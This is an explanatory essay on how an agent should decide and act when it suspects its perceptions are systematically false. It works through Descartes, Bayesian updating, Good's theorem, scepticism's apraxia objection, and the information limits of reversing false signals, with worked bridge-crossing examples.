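# How to act when you believe your senses are deceiving you

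## The problem and the terms needed to state it

In philosophy and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions based on what it believes about the world. Most of these beliefs come from perception, which is sometimes wrong. Usually the errors are small and scattered, and the agent can tolerate them. It is harder to know how to act when the agent believes its perceptions are systematically false, perhaps because someone is manipulating what it perceives. The agent must still choose what to do. For example, a walker who suspects that her eyes are misleading her about the bridge ahead must either cross or stay where she is, and staying also has consequences.

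She could shut her eyes and rely on what she already knew. She could believe the opposite of what she sees, but this can fail even when her eyes are wrong. Or she could keep looking and change how much weight she gives to what she sees. To choose sensibly, she needs to know what kind of error she suspects, how strongly she suspects it, and what she stands to gain or lose at the bridge.

### Descartes's demon

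The best-known version of the suspicion comes from the French philosopher René Descartes, in his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes had noticed that many opinions he had held since his youth were false, which made everything he had built on them doubtful. In the First Meditation he sets out to discard all his opinions and start again. Proving each one false would take forever, so he rejects any opinion he finds a reason to doubt, and he looks for reasons to doubt their common source, the senses.

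Descartes first observes that the senses mislead people about small or distant things, but this gives him little reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a dressing gown, holding a piece of paper. However, he has dreamt exactly this while lying undressed in bed, and he can find no certain mark that separates waking from sleep. Dreaming would not cast doubt on arithmetic, because two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. He then asks how he knows that an all-powerful God has not made the earth and sky seem to exist when they do not, and has not made him go wrong every time he adds two and three. Denying that such a God exists does not remove the doubt, Descartes argues, because the weaker the cause of his existence, the likelier it is that he is so imperfect as to err constantly.

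Descartes introduces the demon only after all this, as a being "exceedingly potent and deceitful" that has put all its skill into deceiving him. He resolves to suppose that the sky, the earth, colours, shapes and sounds are illusions the demon has laid as traps, and that he himself has no hands, eyes, flesh or blood but falsely believes he does.

Descartes uses the demon to resist habit, not to add a new argument for doubt. By that point he thinks he has already shown that he can doubt everything he used to believe. But his old opinions keep coming back because, as he admits, they are still highly probable and much more reasonable to believe than to deny. He therefore decides to pretend for a while that they are all false, so that the new prejudice balances the old one. He is confident that no danger or error will come of this, "since the end I now seek is not action but knowledge".

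Pierre Gassendi, a philosopher and early critic of Descartes, thought the pretence unnecessary. In *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (Jonathan Bennett's version, 2006), he asks why Descartes did not simply call his earlier beliefs uncertain, since treating them as false looks more like acquiring a new prejudice than dropping an old one. Descartes replies that one straightens a curved stick by bending it the other way. He also says that it would be foolish not to trust the senses in practical plans, and that the ancient sceptics whose friends had to stop them falling off precipices deserved to be laughed at. Near the start of *Principles of Philosophy* (Bennett's version, 2008), he repeats as a rule that the doubt should be kept for thinking about the truth, because in everyday life people often have to act on what is merely probable, and sometimes have to choose between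 two options when neither looks more probable.

### What changes when the agent has to act

Descartes's exemption covers someone who supposes, as an exercise, that his senses deceive him, but not someone standing at the bridge who believes they do.

In the study, an inquirer can withhold judgement about whether the bridge is sound and lose only time, but a walker who neither crosses nor refuses to cross has in effect refused. The size of the doubt also matters to the walker. Descartes can reject an opinion on the slightest suspicion because he is looking for certainty, but she should treat a one-in-a-million suspicion of her eyes very differently from a forty per cent suspicion. Deliberate overcorrection can also do harm once she has to act. Pretending that everything she sees is false is a good way to counter a habit of thought, provided that she stops before she does anything, because otherwise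 she will be acting on the pretence.

Descartes's practical advice was to trust the senses and go by what is probable. Ordinarily, trusting the senses is a way of going by what is probable, because what we perceive is probably true. An agent with real grounds to suspect its senses can't rely on this. It can still go by what is probable, but it has to work out what that is given that its senses may be wrong.

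### Perception as a channel

The *state* is how the world actually is in the respect that matters to the decision, such as a bridge being sound or broken. A *channel* is any route by which evidence about the state reaches the agent, such as sight, an instrument or another person's report. A *signal* is what a channel shows on one occasion, for instance that the bridge looks sound.

The vocabulary comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). The paper defines the channel as the medium that carries a signal from transmitter to receiver, such as a pair of wires, a band of radio frequencies, or a beam of light. The receiver ordinarily reconstructs the message by inverting the transmitter's operation. A perceiving agent is in roughly the receiver's position, because it has a signal and wants to recover the state of the world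 from it. But nobody designed the world as a transmitter for the agent, and the agent may not know what operation lies between the state and what it sees.

The *accuracy* of a channel, written q, is the probability that its signal matches the state. With two possible states, a channel with q = 1 is always right, and one with q = 0.5 does no better than a coin flip. A channel is *unreliable* if its signals have little or no correlation with the truth, so that q is near 0.5. It is *anti-reliable* if q is well below 0.5, so that it is wrong more often than chance. People ordinarily call both kinds unreliable, but the errors of an anti-reliable channel carry information. An agent that knows its eye is almost always wrong can learn a great deal about the bridge from what it sees, while an agent whose eye is right half the time can learn nothing.

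A single number fully describes a channel's reliability only when the channel errs equally often in both states. For a smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast but never misses a fire, we need two numbers, the rate of false alarms and the rate of missed fires.

### Credence, Bayes's rule and expected utility

A *credence* is an agent's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies the norms that credences should follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms. The first is that credences should obey the laws of probability, so if exactly one of several possibilities must be true, an agent's credences in them should add up to 1.

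One argument for this norm uses bets. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and will buy a bet at any price her credence makes fair. She pays $75 for a ticket that wins $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if it is false. She has spent $105 and will collect $100 whatever happens. Critics reply that a person may be very confident and still hate betting. They also object that a sure loss of money is a practical reason for a norm about belief, and one might want a reason related to truth instead. This second objection has less force when the question is how to act.

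The other norm governs change. When evidence arrives, the agent drops its credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero. It then scales up the credences in the remaining possibilities by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. Possibilities that fit the evidence equally well keep their old ratio, since the evidence gives no reason to favour either. Bayes's rule is the same procedure written as a formula:

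P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) / P(signal)

The left side is the credence the agent should have in the state after seeing the signal. The right side is the agent's earlier credence in the state, multiplied by the probability of that signal if the state holds and divided by the overall probability of the signal. The channel's accuracy enters the formula through P(signal | state).

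The formula requires a starting credence, and Bayesians disagree about how to choose it. Subjective Bayesians permit any starting credence that obeys the probability laws. Objective Bayesians want credence spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some of them, a principle that has long been controversial. The dispute matters to anyone who suspects her senses, because her conclusions can depend heavily on her initial credence that they deceive her.

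To decide what to do, an agent needs not only credences but also a measure of how good or bad each outcome would be, its *utility*. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The standard advice is to choose an action with the highest expected utility. *Decision Theory*, a survey of the subject, gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that her boat is seaworthy. What she should do depends on that probability and on how strongly she wants to take the trip and to avoid drowning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of good means to one's ends. It also lists four challenges to the theory: infinite values, goods that cannot be compared,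 aversion to risk, and credences too vague to express as a single number. The last challenge applies to someone who suspects deception but cannot easily say how strongly.

### Four things that "my senses deceive me" can mean

*Noise* is random error. Someone reading a house number across a dark street may mistake a 3 for an 8 on one glance and not on the next. The errors Descartes describes about small and distant objects are noise. No rule links such mistakes to the truth closely enough to let the person correct each one, so the sensible response is to give each glance moderate weight and look again or, better, cross the street. Another glance from the same spot helps less than it seems to, because the darkness that caused the first mistake is still there.

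A *fixed distortion* is a rule that turns states into false signals and does not change in response to the agent. For example, a bathroom scale might always read three kilograms too heavy. Twenty weighings will all give the same wrong result, so repetition, which corrects for noise, does not help. Subtracting three kilograms gives the true weight. Communication engineers also distinguish distortion, which the inverse operation can in principle undo, from noise, which does not alter the signal in the same way each time and so cannot always be removed. To correct a distortion, the agent must know the rule, and the rule must give different signals for different states. A scale that shows 100 for everyone above 100 kilograms is consistent, but no subtraction will recover their true weight.

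An *adaptive deceiver* chooses signals based on how he expects the agent to respond. A used-car dealer knows that buyers listen to the engine, so he warms it up before they arrive to hide the rattle it makes when cold. Once buyers learn to feel the bonnet first and distrust a warm engine, he lets it cool and hides the fault some other way. A correction that works against the bathroom scale works against the dealer only until he finds out about it. The buyer has to ask what the dealer wants her to believe and how he would respond to each habit she might adopt. It would also help her to find a source of information he does not control, such as her own mechanic.

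*Total deception* is the hypothesis that every channel is false, so the agent cannot use one perception to check another. The everyday example is a dream. A dreamer who wonders whether he is asleep may pinch himself or ask a bystander, but he dreams the pinch and the bystander too. He therefore has to decide based on what he believed before he looked and on what is at stake. Even this basis is insecure, because his reasons for suspecting total deception presumably came through some channel as well.

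Noise, fixed distortion and dreams can all mislead you without a deceiver, although the word "deceive" suggests one. Descartes saw this when he argued that the less powerful the cause of his existence, the more likely he was to be always in error. His demon, however, is both an adaptive deceiver and a total deception, because it is cunning and controls everything he perceives. In practical life the two usually occur separately. The dealer adapts, but he controls only one car. The demon is therefore a poor model for most suspicions people have. Someone who reasons as if she faced it will give up on the mechanic, even though the dealer doesn't control him.

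### The bridge

For example, an agent stands in front of a bridge that is either sound or broken, each with probability 1/2. Crossing has a utility of +10 if the bridge is sound and −10 if it is broken, and waiting has a utility of 0. If p is the agent's credence that the bridge is sound, the expected utility of crossing is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. At p = 1/2 this is 0, the same as waiting, so before it looks, the agent is in the position Descartes mentioned, with no reason to prefer either option. Crossing has the higher expected utility if p rises above 1/2, and waiting does if p falls below it.

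The agent's only channel is its eye, which is either normal or inverted. A normal eye is right 95% of the time (q = 0.95), and an inverted eye 5% of the time (q = 0.05). An inverted eye works like a normal one with its two signals swapped, so its reports combine a fixed distortion with a little noise. The agent does not know which kind it has. It assigns probability d to having an inverted eye, and the kind of eye is independent of the condition of the bridge.

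Suppose that d = 0.2, and that the agent looks and the bridge looks sound. Before the look there were four possibilities:

| Bridge and eye | Credence before | Probability of "looks sound" | Product | Credence after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound, normal eye | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 0.76 |
| Sound, inverted eye | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Broken, normal eye | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
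| Broken, inverted eye | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.19 |

Each row covers two cases, one in which the bridge looks sound and one in which it looks broken. The bridge looks sound, so the agent rules out the second case in every row. The products are its credences in the remaining cases. They add up to 0.5, so the agent divides each by 0.5 to make the total 1 again. Its credence that the bridge is sound is now 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77. It would have been 0.95 if the agent had trusted its eye completely, so a one-in-five suspicion of inversion has made the evidence much weaker but not worthless.

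For any d, the credence after the bridge looks sound is 0.95(1 − d) + 0.05d, or 0.95 − 0.9d. At d = 0.5 this equals 0.5, and the agent has learned nothing about the bridge by looking. Neither eye has much noise, and either would be highly informative to an agent that knew which one it had. The signal is useless at d = 0.5 because the agent doesn't know which eye it has.

The table also shows that the agent's credence in having an inverted eye is 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.20 after the look, the same as before. A bridge that is as likely to be broken as sound will look sound half the time to either kind of eye, so the agent learns something about the bridge but nothing about its eye. To learn about its eye, it needs other evidence about the bridge to compare with what it sees.

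## What it costs to ignore the senses

An agent that suspects its eyes are deceiving it can keep them from misleading it by ignoring what it sees. Greek philosophers argued for centuries about whether a person could live that way.

### The charge that a sceptic could not act

Pyrrho of Elis, who lived in the fourth and third centuries BC, taught that nothing is any more one way than another. In *Vitae philosophorum*, a collection of philosophers' lives from the third century AD, Diogenes Laertius tells the story Descartes laughed at, in which Pyrrho lived by this teaching. He took no precautions, did not rely on his senses, and walked on regardless of carts, precipices and dogs. Diogenes cites an earlier writer, Antigonus of Carystus, who said that Pyrrho survived because his friends followed close behind him.

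Diogenes also records a denial by Aenesidemus, a later Pyrrhonian, who said that Pyrrho suspended judgement only in his philosophy and did not lack foresight in everyday life. Pyrrho lived to be nearly ninety, which fits this version better, although attentive friends might also explain it. In both versions he depended on someone's eyesight, either his friends' if Antigonus is right or his own if Aenesidemus is.

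The general complaint is called the *apraxia* objection, from the Greek for inaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism*, critics raised it against the sceptics more than any other objection. Even leaving a room without running into a wall seems to involve beliefs about where the wall is. Grgić (2016), in *Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs*, states the objection as a dilemma: a sceptic who applied his scepticism to daily life would do nothing, and a sceptic who does anything has given up his scepticism.

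The sceptics replied that they could act on how things appear without believing that things are that way. Sextus Empiricus, whose *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* is the fullest surviving account of the school, says that sceptics eat when they are hungry, keep local customs and practise trades without holding a theory about what lies behind appearances. Other sceptics said they were guided by what seemed plausible or convincing. Whether anyone can do this without having beliefs is still disputed. But on any reading, the sceptic who follows appearances still uses his senses to walk around a wall, even though he no longer vouches for them.

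This reply doesn't help an agent that believes its senses are deceiving it. Sextus's sceptic has no opinion about whether the appearance is true, so he loses nothing by following it. But if the walker at the bridge thinks her eye probably shows her the opposite of the truth, a bridge that looks sound gives her a reason not to cross.

David Hume revived the charge in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that if everyone steadily followed Pyrrhonian principles, all conversation and action would stop, and people would lie in a stupor until they died of hunger or other unmet needs. He did not expect this to happen, because "Nature is always too strong for principle", and the first trivial event of the day would dispel the sceptic's doubts. Hume's argument concerns total scepticism, so it doesn't show what an agent loses by ignoring one eye it doubts on one occasion. We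 need decision theory to work that out.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good argued in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* that using more evidence leads to better decisions in expectation. He was answering a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) describes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on everything he knows about a horse to one based only on the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, since each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell traces Good's idea back to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and to a note that Frank Ramsey left unpublished.

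Good proved that making a free observation before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility, as calculated from the agent's own credences. For the proof, let P be the agent's credences, a an act, s a state, e a signal, and u(a, s) the utility of act a in state s.

1. An agent that chooses now takes the act with the highest expected utility. Choosing now is therefore worth the maximum, over acts, of Σₛ P(s) u(a, s).
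2. The credence P(s) is the sum of P(s and e) over all the signals the agent might see. The expected utility of each act therefore splits into one part per signal. Call the part for signal e g(a, e) = Σₛ P(s and e) u(a, s). Choosing now is worth maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e).
3. An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each signal. After seeing e, it picks the act with the largest g(a, e). Looking first is worth Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e).
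4. Let a* be the act the agent would have chosen without looking. For every signal, maxₐ g(a, e) is at least g(a*, e). Adding these up over the signals, looking first is worth at least as much as choosing a* now.

An agent that looks can still do what it would have done without looking. It gains from looking unless the same act is best whatever the signal is.

The theorem applies even to unreliable channels. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate this with a racing tipster. The bettor needn't think the tipster is reliable. If he has some opinion about how reliable the tipster is, the theorem implies that listening can't hurt in expectation. They also point out that the tip may still mislead him on the day. The theorem compares averages that the agent computes from its own credences before it looks.

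### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if the observation uses up nothing, including time and opportunities, so it doesn't justify checking forever. The observation also must not change the state or spoil any of the acts. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked at the crucial moment whether he is sure it is dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. Information can also spoil an act without changing anything physical. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first find out, for free, who the villain is. She is right to refuse, because knowing would spoil the novel.

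The agent must also be certain that it will respond to the signal properly, by following Bayes's rule and then choosing the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who has a good reason not to look, because he believes that his captor is about to put a worm into his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes.

The prisoner's problem differs from the walker's, and Skyrms's more general version of the theorem shows how. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* had already extended Good's result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light that leaves someone only fairly sure of what she saw. Skyrms found that the theorem needs hardly any assumption about the evidence, provided that the agent regards the coming change in its credences as learning. Roughly, if the agent supposes that it will be 70% confident of something after looking,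 then on that supposition it should be 70% confident of it now. The walker can meet this condition even if she thinks her eye is often wrong, because she can allow for the errors when she updates, so distrusting her eyes doesn't make her an exception to Good's theorem. The prisoner can't meet it, because he expects the updating itself to be faulty, and this distrust of one's own future reasoning can be an exception.

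Two further exceptions are more contested. Ahmed and Salow take one from an example by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. An unmarked clock has a single hand with sixty possible positions, and a glance locates the hand only to within one position. The agent can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the agent now has a credence of two thirds in "even" and buys the losing bet. She would buy the losing bet wherever the hand was, and she can work this out beforehand, so she should refuse to look. The example works only if she can receive evidence without knowing exactly which evidence she has received. Otherwise she could work out that the hand was at the middle position. The result also depends on how she divides her credence among the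 three positions. If the glance made her 80% confident of the middle one, she would buy the winning bet.

In Schwarz's example, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would pick if you had no evidence, and has put a dollar in that one. A stranger offers you a note about which box has the money, and you think the note is 90% likely to be right. Without the note you would pick as predicted and get the dollar, but if you read it you would follow it and get 90 cents on average. (Schwarz assumes causal decision theory, on which an agent weighs only what its acts bring about.) The note makes you worse off because the psychologist has already put the money in the box you would pick without it.

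None of these exceptions applies to a walker who can look at a bridge without giving anything up and who knows how reliable her eyesight is. We can calculate how much she gains by looking.

### The price of shutting one's eyes at the bridge

Suppose the agent at the bridge knows the accuracy q of its eye. If it doesn't look, its best expected utility is 0, because crossing is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability.

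In the first case, q is above 1/2. Half the time the bridge looks sound, which raises the agent's credence that it is sound to q and gives crossing an expected utility of 20q − 10. The other half of the time the bridge looks broken, so the agent waits and gets 0. Looking is therefore worth ½(20q − 10), or 5(2q − 1).

If q is below 1/2, the agent should cross when the bridge looks broken, because its credence that the bridge is sound is then 1 − q. The same calculation gives 5(1 − 2q). A single formula covers both cases:

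value of looking = 5|2q − 1|

A perfect eye is worth 5. An eye that is right 95% of the time is worth 4.5, and so is one that is right 5% of the time, if the agent knows this. An eye that is right 60% of the time is worth 1. An eye is worth nothing only if it is right exactly half the time, and that is the only case in which the agent loses nothing by ignoring it.

The formula also covers an agent that is unsure whether its eye is inverted, provided that its uncertainty is accurate. With a one-in-five chance of inversion, the eye's overall accuracy is 0.77, so looking is worth 2.7, compared with 4.5 without the suspicion. An agent that shuts its eye because of the suspicion loses the remaining 2.7 as well.

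Ignoring weak evidence does less harm when the agent already has a firm opinion. If it starts out 90% confident that the bridge is sound, it will cross without looking. With q = 0.6, a bridge that looks broken lowers its credence only to about 0.86, and it still crosses. Any known accuracy between 0.1 and 0.9 leaves the choice unchanged, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring its eye. This is probably why ignoring a doubtful source so often feels harmless. People who do it are usually confident already, and if that confidence is justified, it often is harmless.

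### An agent that ignores everything

A walker who shuts her eyes still relies on her earlier perceptions, because she built her prior beliefs from them. She has seen bridges before, she remembers last winter's flood, and she heard from somebody that this path leads to the village. If she suspects that her senses have always deceived her, she has as much reason to doubt those beliefs as the view in front of her.

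An agent who distrusts her senses might have a reason to rely on her memories instead. If she thinks somebody drugged her at breakfast, yesterday's memories are better evidence than what she sees today. But this depends on when the deception began, and she needs evidence for that. Torsell explains that Good treated an agent's stored evidence as a record, so consulting it is another observation, which his theorem recommends making if it costs nothing. An agent who refused all observation would therefore have to stop consulting her stored evidence too.

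An agent that ignored its senses would also have trouble moving. Decision theorists usually treat crossing a bridge as a single act that an agent can perform once it has chosen to, but a person needs to know where her legs are the whole way across. Most of this information comes from *proprioception*, the sense of the position and movement of one's own body, which people hardly notice because it rarely fails.

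In 1971, when Ian Waterman was 19, an illness destroyed the nerve fibres that carried touch and proprioception from his body below the neck. He could still feel pain and temperature, and the nerves to his muscles still worked, so he was not paralysed. But he could not feel what his limbs did when he moved them. At first he could not sit, stand or feed himself, and his arms drifted without his knowing it when he wasn't watching them. The neurologist Jonathan Cole tells Waterman's story in *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991).

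Waterman taught himself to move again by watching his body and planning each movement. He took about a year to learn to stand. He eventually walked, drove a car and held a job, which very few people with this condition have managed. But he had to concentrate constantly, and if the lights went out while he was standing, he fell.

Some movement is possible without sensory feedback. *Manual Motor Performance in a Deafferented Man* (John Rothwell and colleagues, 1982) describes another patient, who had lost most of the feeling in his hands. With his eyes closed, he could still move individual fingers and trace shapes in the air. But without vision he could not hold a muscle contraction steady for more than a second or two, and in daily life he could not write with a pen, fasten his shirt buttons or hold a cup in one hand. A person can flick a finger without feedback, but walking across a bridge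 requires control for much longer than a second or two.

The apraxia objection is therefore right that someone who ignored all their senses could not act, though not quite for the reason its proponents gave. They thought that a person without beliefs would have no reason to act. Waterman had plenty of beliefs and reasons, but he still could not stand in the dark. He recovered as much as he did because his sight gave him some of the information he had lost.

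### The best case for ignoring

Everything so far has assumed that the agent is right about its channel. The gain in Good's theorem is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent at the bridge believes its eye is normal when it is actually inverted. It expects to gain 4.5 on average by looking, but it crosses when the bridge looks sound, which is mostly when the bridge is broken, so it loses 4.5 on average. An agent that trusts an eye with real accuracy r gets 5(2r − 1) on average. If r is below 1/2, this is less than the 0 it would get with its eyes shut.

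Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that Good's theorem can fail for agents that process information badly, for instance by taking signals at face value. A manipulator looks for such agents. The used-car dealer wants a buyer who has learned from honest sellers that a smooth engine means a good car. Her estimate of how reliable that sign is may be correct for cars in general but badly wrong for the car he has prepared for her.

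habryka (2025), in *Paranoia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which its author helps to run, makes the most developed case for responding to such people by blinding oneself. The post starts from a standard model in economics, the market for lemons. Buyers can't tell good used cars from defective ones, so they offer less, owners of good cars withdraw them, and the average quality falls further. An inspection would normally solve the problem. But in habryka's version the dealer also owns the inspection business, and he has just opened another business that certifies inspectors. Any check the buyer thinks of may be one that the dealer has already corrupted.

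According to habryka, nobody has a general solution to the problem of deceptive senses, and people fall back on rough defences. They try to get rid of the deceivers, become unpredictable, or stop listening. A general who suspects that the enemy controls his spies ignores their reports. American courts keep much relevant evidence from juries, partly so that clever lawyers can't trick them with it. People who use these defences choose to be less informed, and habryka thinks the defences become more attractive as the opponent gets smarter.

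Commenters on the post disagree about whether an agent could use Bayes's rule to account for a manipulator instead of ignoring him. One argues that a Bayesian model has no place for an adversary who may harm you in ways you can't model. Another replies that the lemons market fits into a Bayesian model perfectly well, because the buyer knows what the seller is hiding. Both seem right about their own case. An agent using Bayes's rule moves credence only between possibilities she has thought of. A buyer can account for a dealer who warms up the engine once she considers that he might, but if he does something she has never considered, she will be confident and wrong. Ignoring him protects her even from tricks she can't imagine, because she doesn't have to predict what he will do.

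habryka's follow-up post, *Diagonalization* (2025), describes the mechanism in more detail. To steer someone reliably, a manipulator has to learn how she makes decisions, predict how she will respond to different inputs, and find an input that produces the action he wants. If she ignores the inputs he can most easily control, he has fewer to search through and may have to interfere with ones that are harder to control. Against a deceiver whose interests are wholly opposed to hers, ignoring his signals is the safest policy, although proving this takes some game theory.

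But these examples support something narrower than shutting out perception. The general still has scouts and maps. The jury hears many witnesses, and a judge who has seen the disputed evidence decides what to leave out. A commenter on *Paranoia* objects that "blinding" conflates doubting a source's claim, checking it another way, and going somewhere else so that it no longer matters. A buyer who leaves the used-car market does the last of these, but she still needs her senses to find other transport. habryka accepts that the extreme form has significant drawbacks, and *Diagonalization* lists some of the most effective defences as outside its model, including independent auditors and randomised experiments, all of which bring in more evidence.

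*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024) reports simulations of agents that reason about each other's reasoning in a simple game. Thinking several steps ahead produced both successful deception and reasonable scepticism about it, but too much caution in the wrong setting can lead people to see intended harm where there is none. An agent that ignores a trustworthy source because it has imagined a deceiver loses the information from that source and gains no protection.

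### When arguments are the channel

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applies similar reasoning to arguments in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around catastrophes in the sky, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him too. He broke this cycle by reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him must have been false.

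Alexander concluded that in ancient history his sense of being convinced was no evidence of the truth, and that he should keep his prior opinion however good the next argument sounded. He calls this the correct Bayesian response, and it is, if false arguments in the field convince him as often as true ones do. His sense of conviction is then a channel with q = 1/2, and by the formula for the bridge, consulting it has zero value. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because q = 1/2 is the only value at which even someone with no firm prior opinion loses nothing by ignoring a channel.

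He had to look to find out that he was at that point, and he learned it by reading several authors and noticing that they could not all be right. He kept forming opinions about ancient history but took them from professional archaeologists, and he says he still trusts his own reasoning on most other subjects. He thinks most people should be much more reluctant than he is to follow an argument wherever it leads, because a skilled talker could convince them of anything. He admits that this has a drawback, because the people who never learn to ignore convincing arguments, though more likely to become cranks or terrorists, are also the only ones who will notice when something everybody accepts is wrong.

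### Ignoring one channel and ignoring all of them

Waterman, the general and Alexander each lost or gave up one channel and got by on others. To see how much a second channel helps, suppose the walker on the bridge also has a stick, and by tapping the planks she can judge correctly 90% of the time whether the bridge is sound. Her eye still has a one-in-five chance of inversion, so its overall accuracy is 77%. Suppose also that its errors are independent of the stick's.

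Shutting her eyes lowers her expected payoff by 2.7 if she has no stick, but makes no difference on this crossing if she has one. The stick is the better guide when the two disagree, so she would follow it whatever she saw. Tapping alone has an expected payoff of 5(2 × 0.9 − 1) = 4. Even if she were certain that her eye was normal, ignoring it would lower her expected payoff by only 0.5, because the stick would supply most of what she gave up. If she puts the stick down as well, she is back to guessing, and her expected payoff falls to 0.

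Even with the stick, she has a reason to keep her eyes open. What she sees won't change her decision about this bridge, but each time she compares it with what she feels through the stick, she learns a little about which kind of eye she has.

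## When reversing a false perception works and when it fails

An agent that thinks its eyes are misleading it could believe the opposite of what it sees. This sometimes works. If a plumber has swapped the hot and cold labels on a tap, anyone who knows about it can get hot water by turning the handle marked "cold". Reversal works here because the tap has only two options, the labels are always wrong, and the user knows they are. Few cases of suspected deception meet all three conditions.

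### A source that is always wrong

Shannon measured information in *bits*. One bit is the amount needed to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The *capacity* of a channel is the most information it can convey per signal. For a channel with two states and two signals that is equally accurate in both states,

capacity = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

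The *entropy* H(q) measures how uncertain the agent is about whether a signal is right. If q = 1, the agent is sure that the signal is right, so H(q) is 0 and the capacity is 1 bit. The same is true if q = 0, because the agent can be just as sure that the signal is wrong. If q = 1/2, H(q) is 1 and the capacity is 0. Replacing q with 1 − q swaps the two terms of H(q), so it doesn't change the capacity. The walker's normal eye and her inverted eye both have a capacity of 0.71 bits.

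The philosopher Adam Piovarchy similarly argues in *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company* that someone whose guesses are always wrong is more informative than someone who is right 90% of the time (1 bit per guess versus 0.53). He adds that someone who is usually wrong can become less useful as he becomes more accurate. If a forecaster who was always wrong improves until he is right 40% of the time, the information in each forecast falls from 1 bit to 0.03.

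The listener has to know q to get any of this, which is why the walker learns nothing from her eye when d = 0.5.

### Questions with more than two answers

Reversing what a liar says rarely gives you the truth. *On Liars*, by the sixteenth-century French essayist Michel de Montaigne, explains why. If falsehood had only one face, as truth does, we could take the opposite of what a liar told us as certain, but "the reverse of truth has a hundred thousand forms".

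Suppose there are n equally likely states, the agent knows the signal is false, and the channel chooses evenly among the n − 1 wrong answers. The signal then rules out one state and leaves the others equally likely. The agent needed log₂ n bits to identify the state before the signal and needs log₂(n − 1) after it, so the signal conveyed the difference, log₂(n/(n − 1)) bits. A true signal would have conveyed all log₂ n bits.

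| Possible answers | Bits from a false signal | Bits from a true signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 (a die) | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 3.32 |

If a liar named a wrong face of the die at random each time you asked, you would need about eleven answers on average to hear all five wrong faces and work out the right one.

A signal known to be false can be worthless for making a decision. Suppose the walker comes to a river with ten bridges, exactly one of which is sound, and she knows that the one that looks sound to her never is. Each of the other nine then has a 1/9 chance of being sound. Crossing any of them has an expected utility of 20/9 − 10, or about −7.8, so she waits, as she would have done without looking. A true signal would have been worth 10 to her. With only two bridges, a false signal would also be worth 10, because she could take the other bridge. With three or more,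 it is worth nothing, because each remaining bridge has at most a 1/2 chance of being sound, which makes crossing no better than waiting.

Piovarchy thinks people overrate reversal partly because a negative answer covers more possibilities. If Peter predicts that a die will land on 3, anyone who believes "not 3" will be right five times out of six even if Peter is only guessing. If Peter is never right, each of the other five faces has a 1/5 chance, but someone who has to bet on one face would still do better to follow a well-calibrated forecaster who is more than 20% confident in one of them.

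One exception, which Piovarchy mentions, is a question with more right answers than wrong ones. In Russian roulette with one of six chambers loaded, you might ask someone to name an empty chamber. Someone who always answers wrongly will name the loaded one, so you learn that the other five are empty, while someone who always answers correctly identifies only one empty chamber.

The other exception is a liar whose false answer depends on the true one. If he always names the next number up, and says 1 when the die shows 6, you can recover the roll exactly, so his lies convey the full 2.58 bits. You can correct a fixed distortion like this by applying the inverse rule. Believing the opposite is the inverse rule only when there are two possible answers.

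### What a false picture gets right

Reversing every answer can fail even when each question has only two answers, because what the agent sees bears on many questions and may be wrong on only some of them. Suppose someone makes the agent see a blue cube where there is really a red ball. The image is wrong about the colour and the shape, but it correctly shows that something is there and that it is neither green nor a pyramid. An agent that reversed every answer would conclude that the object was green, that it was a pyramid, and that it did not exist.

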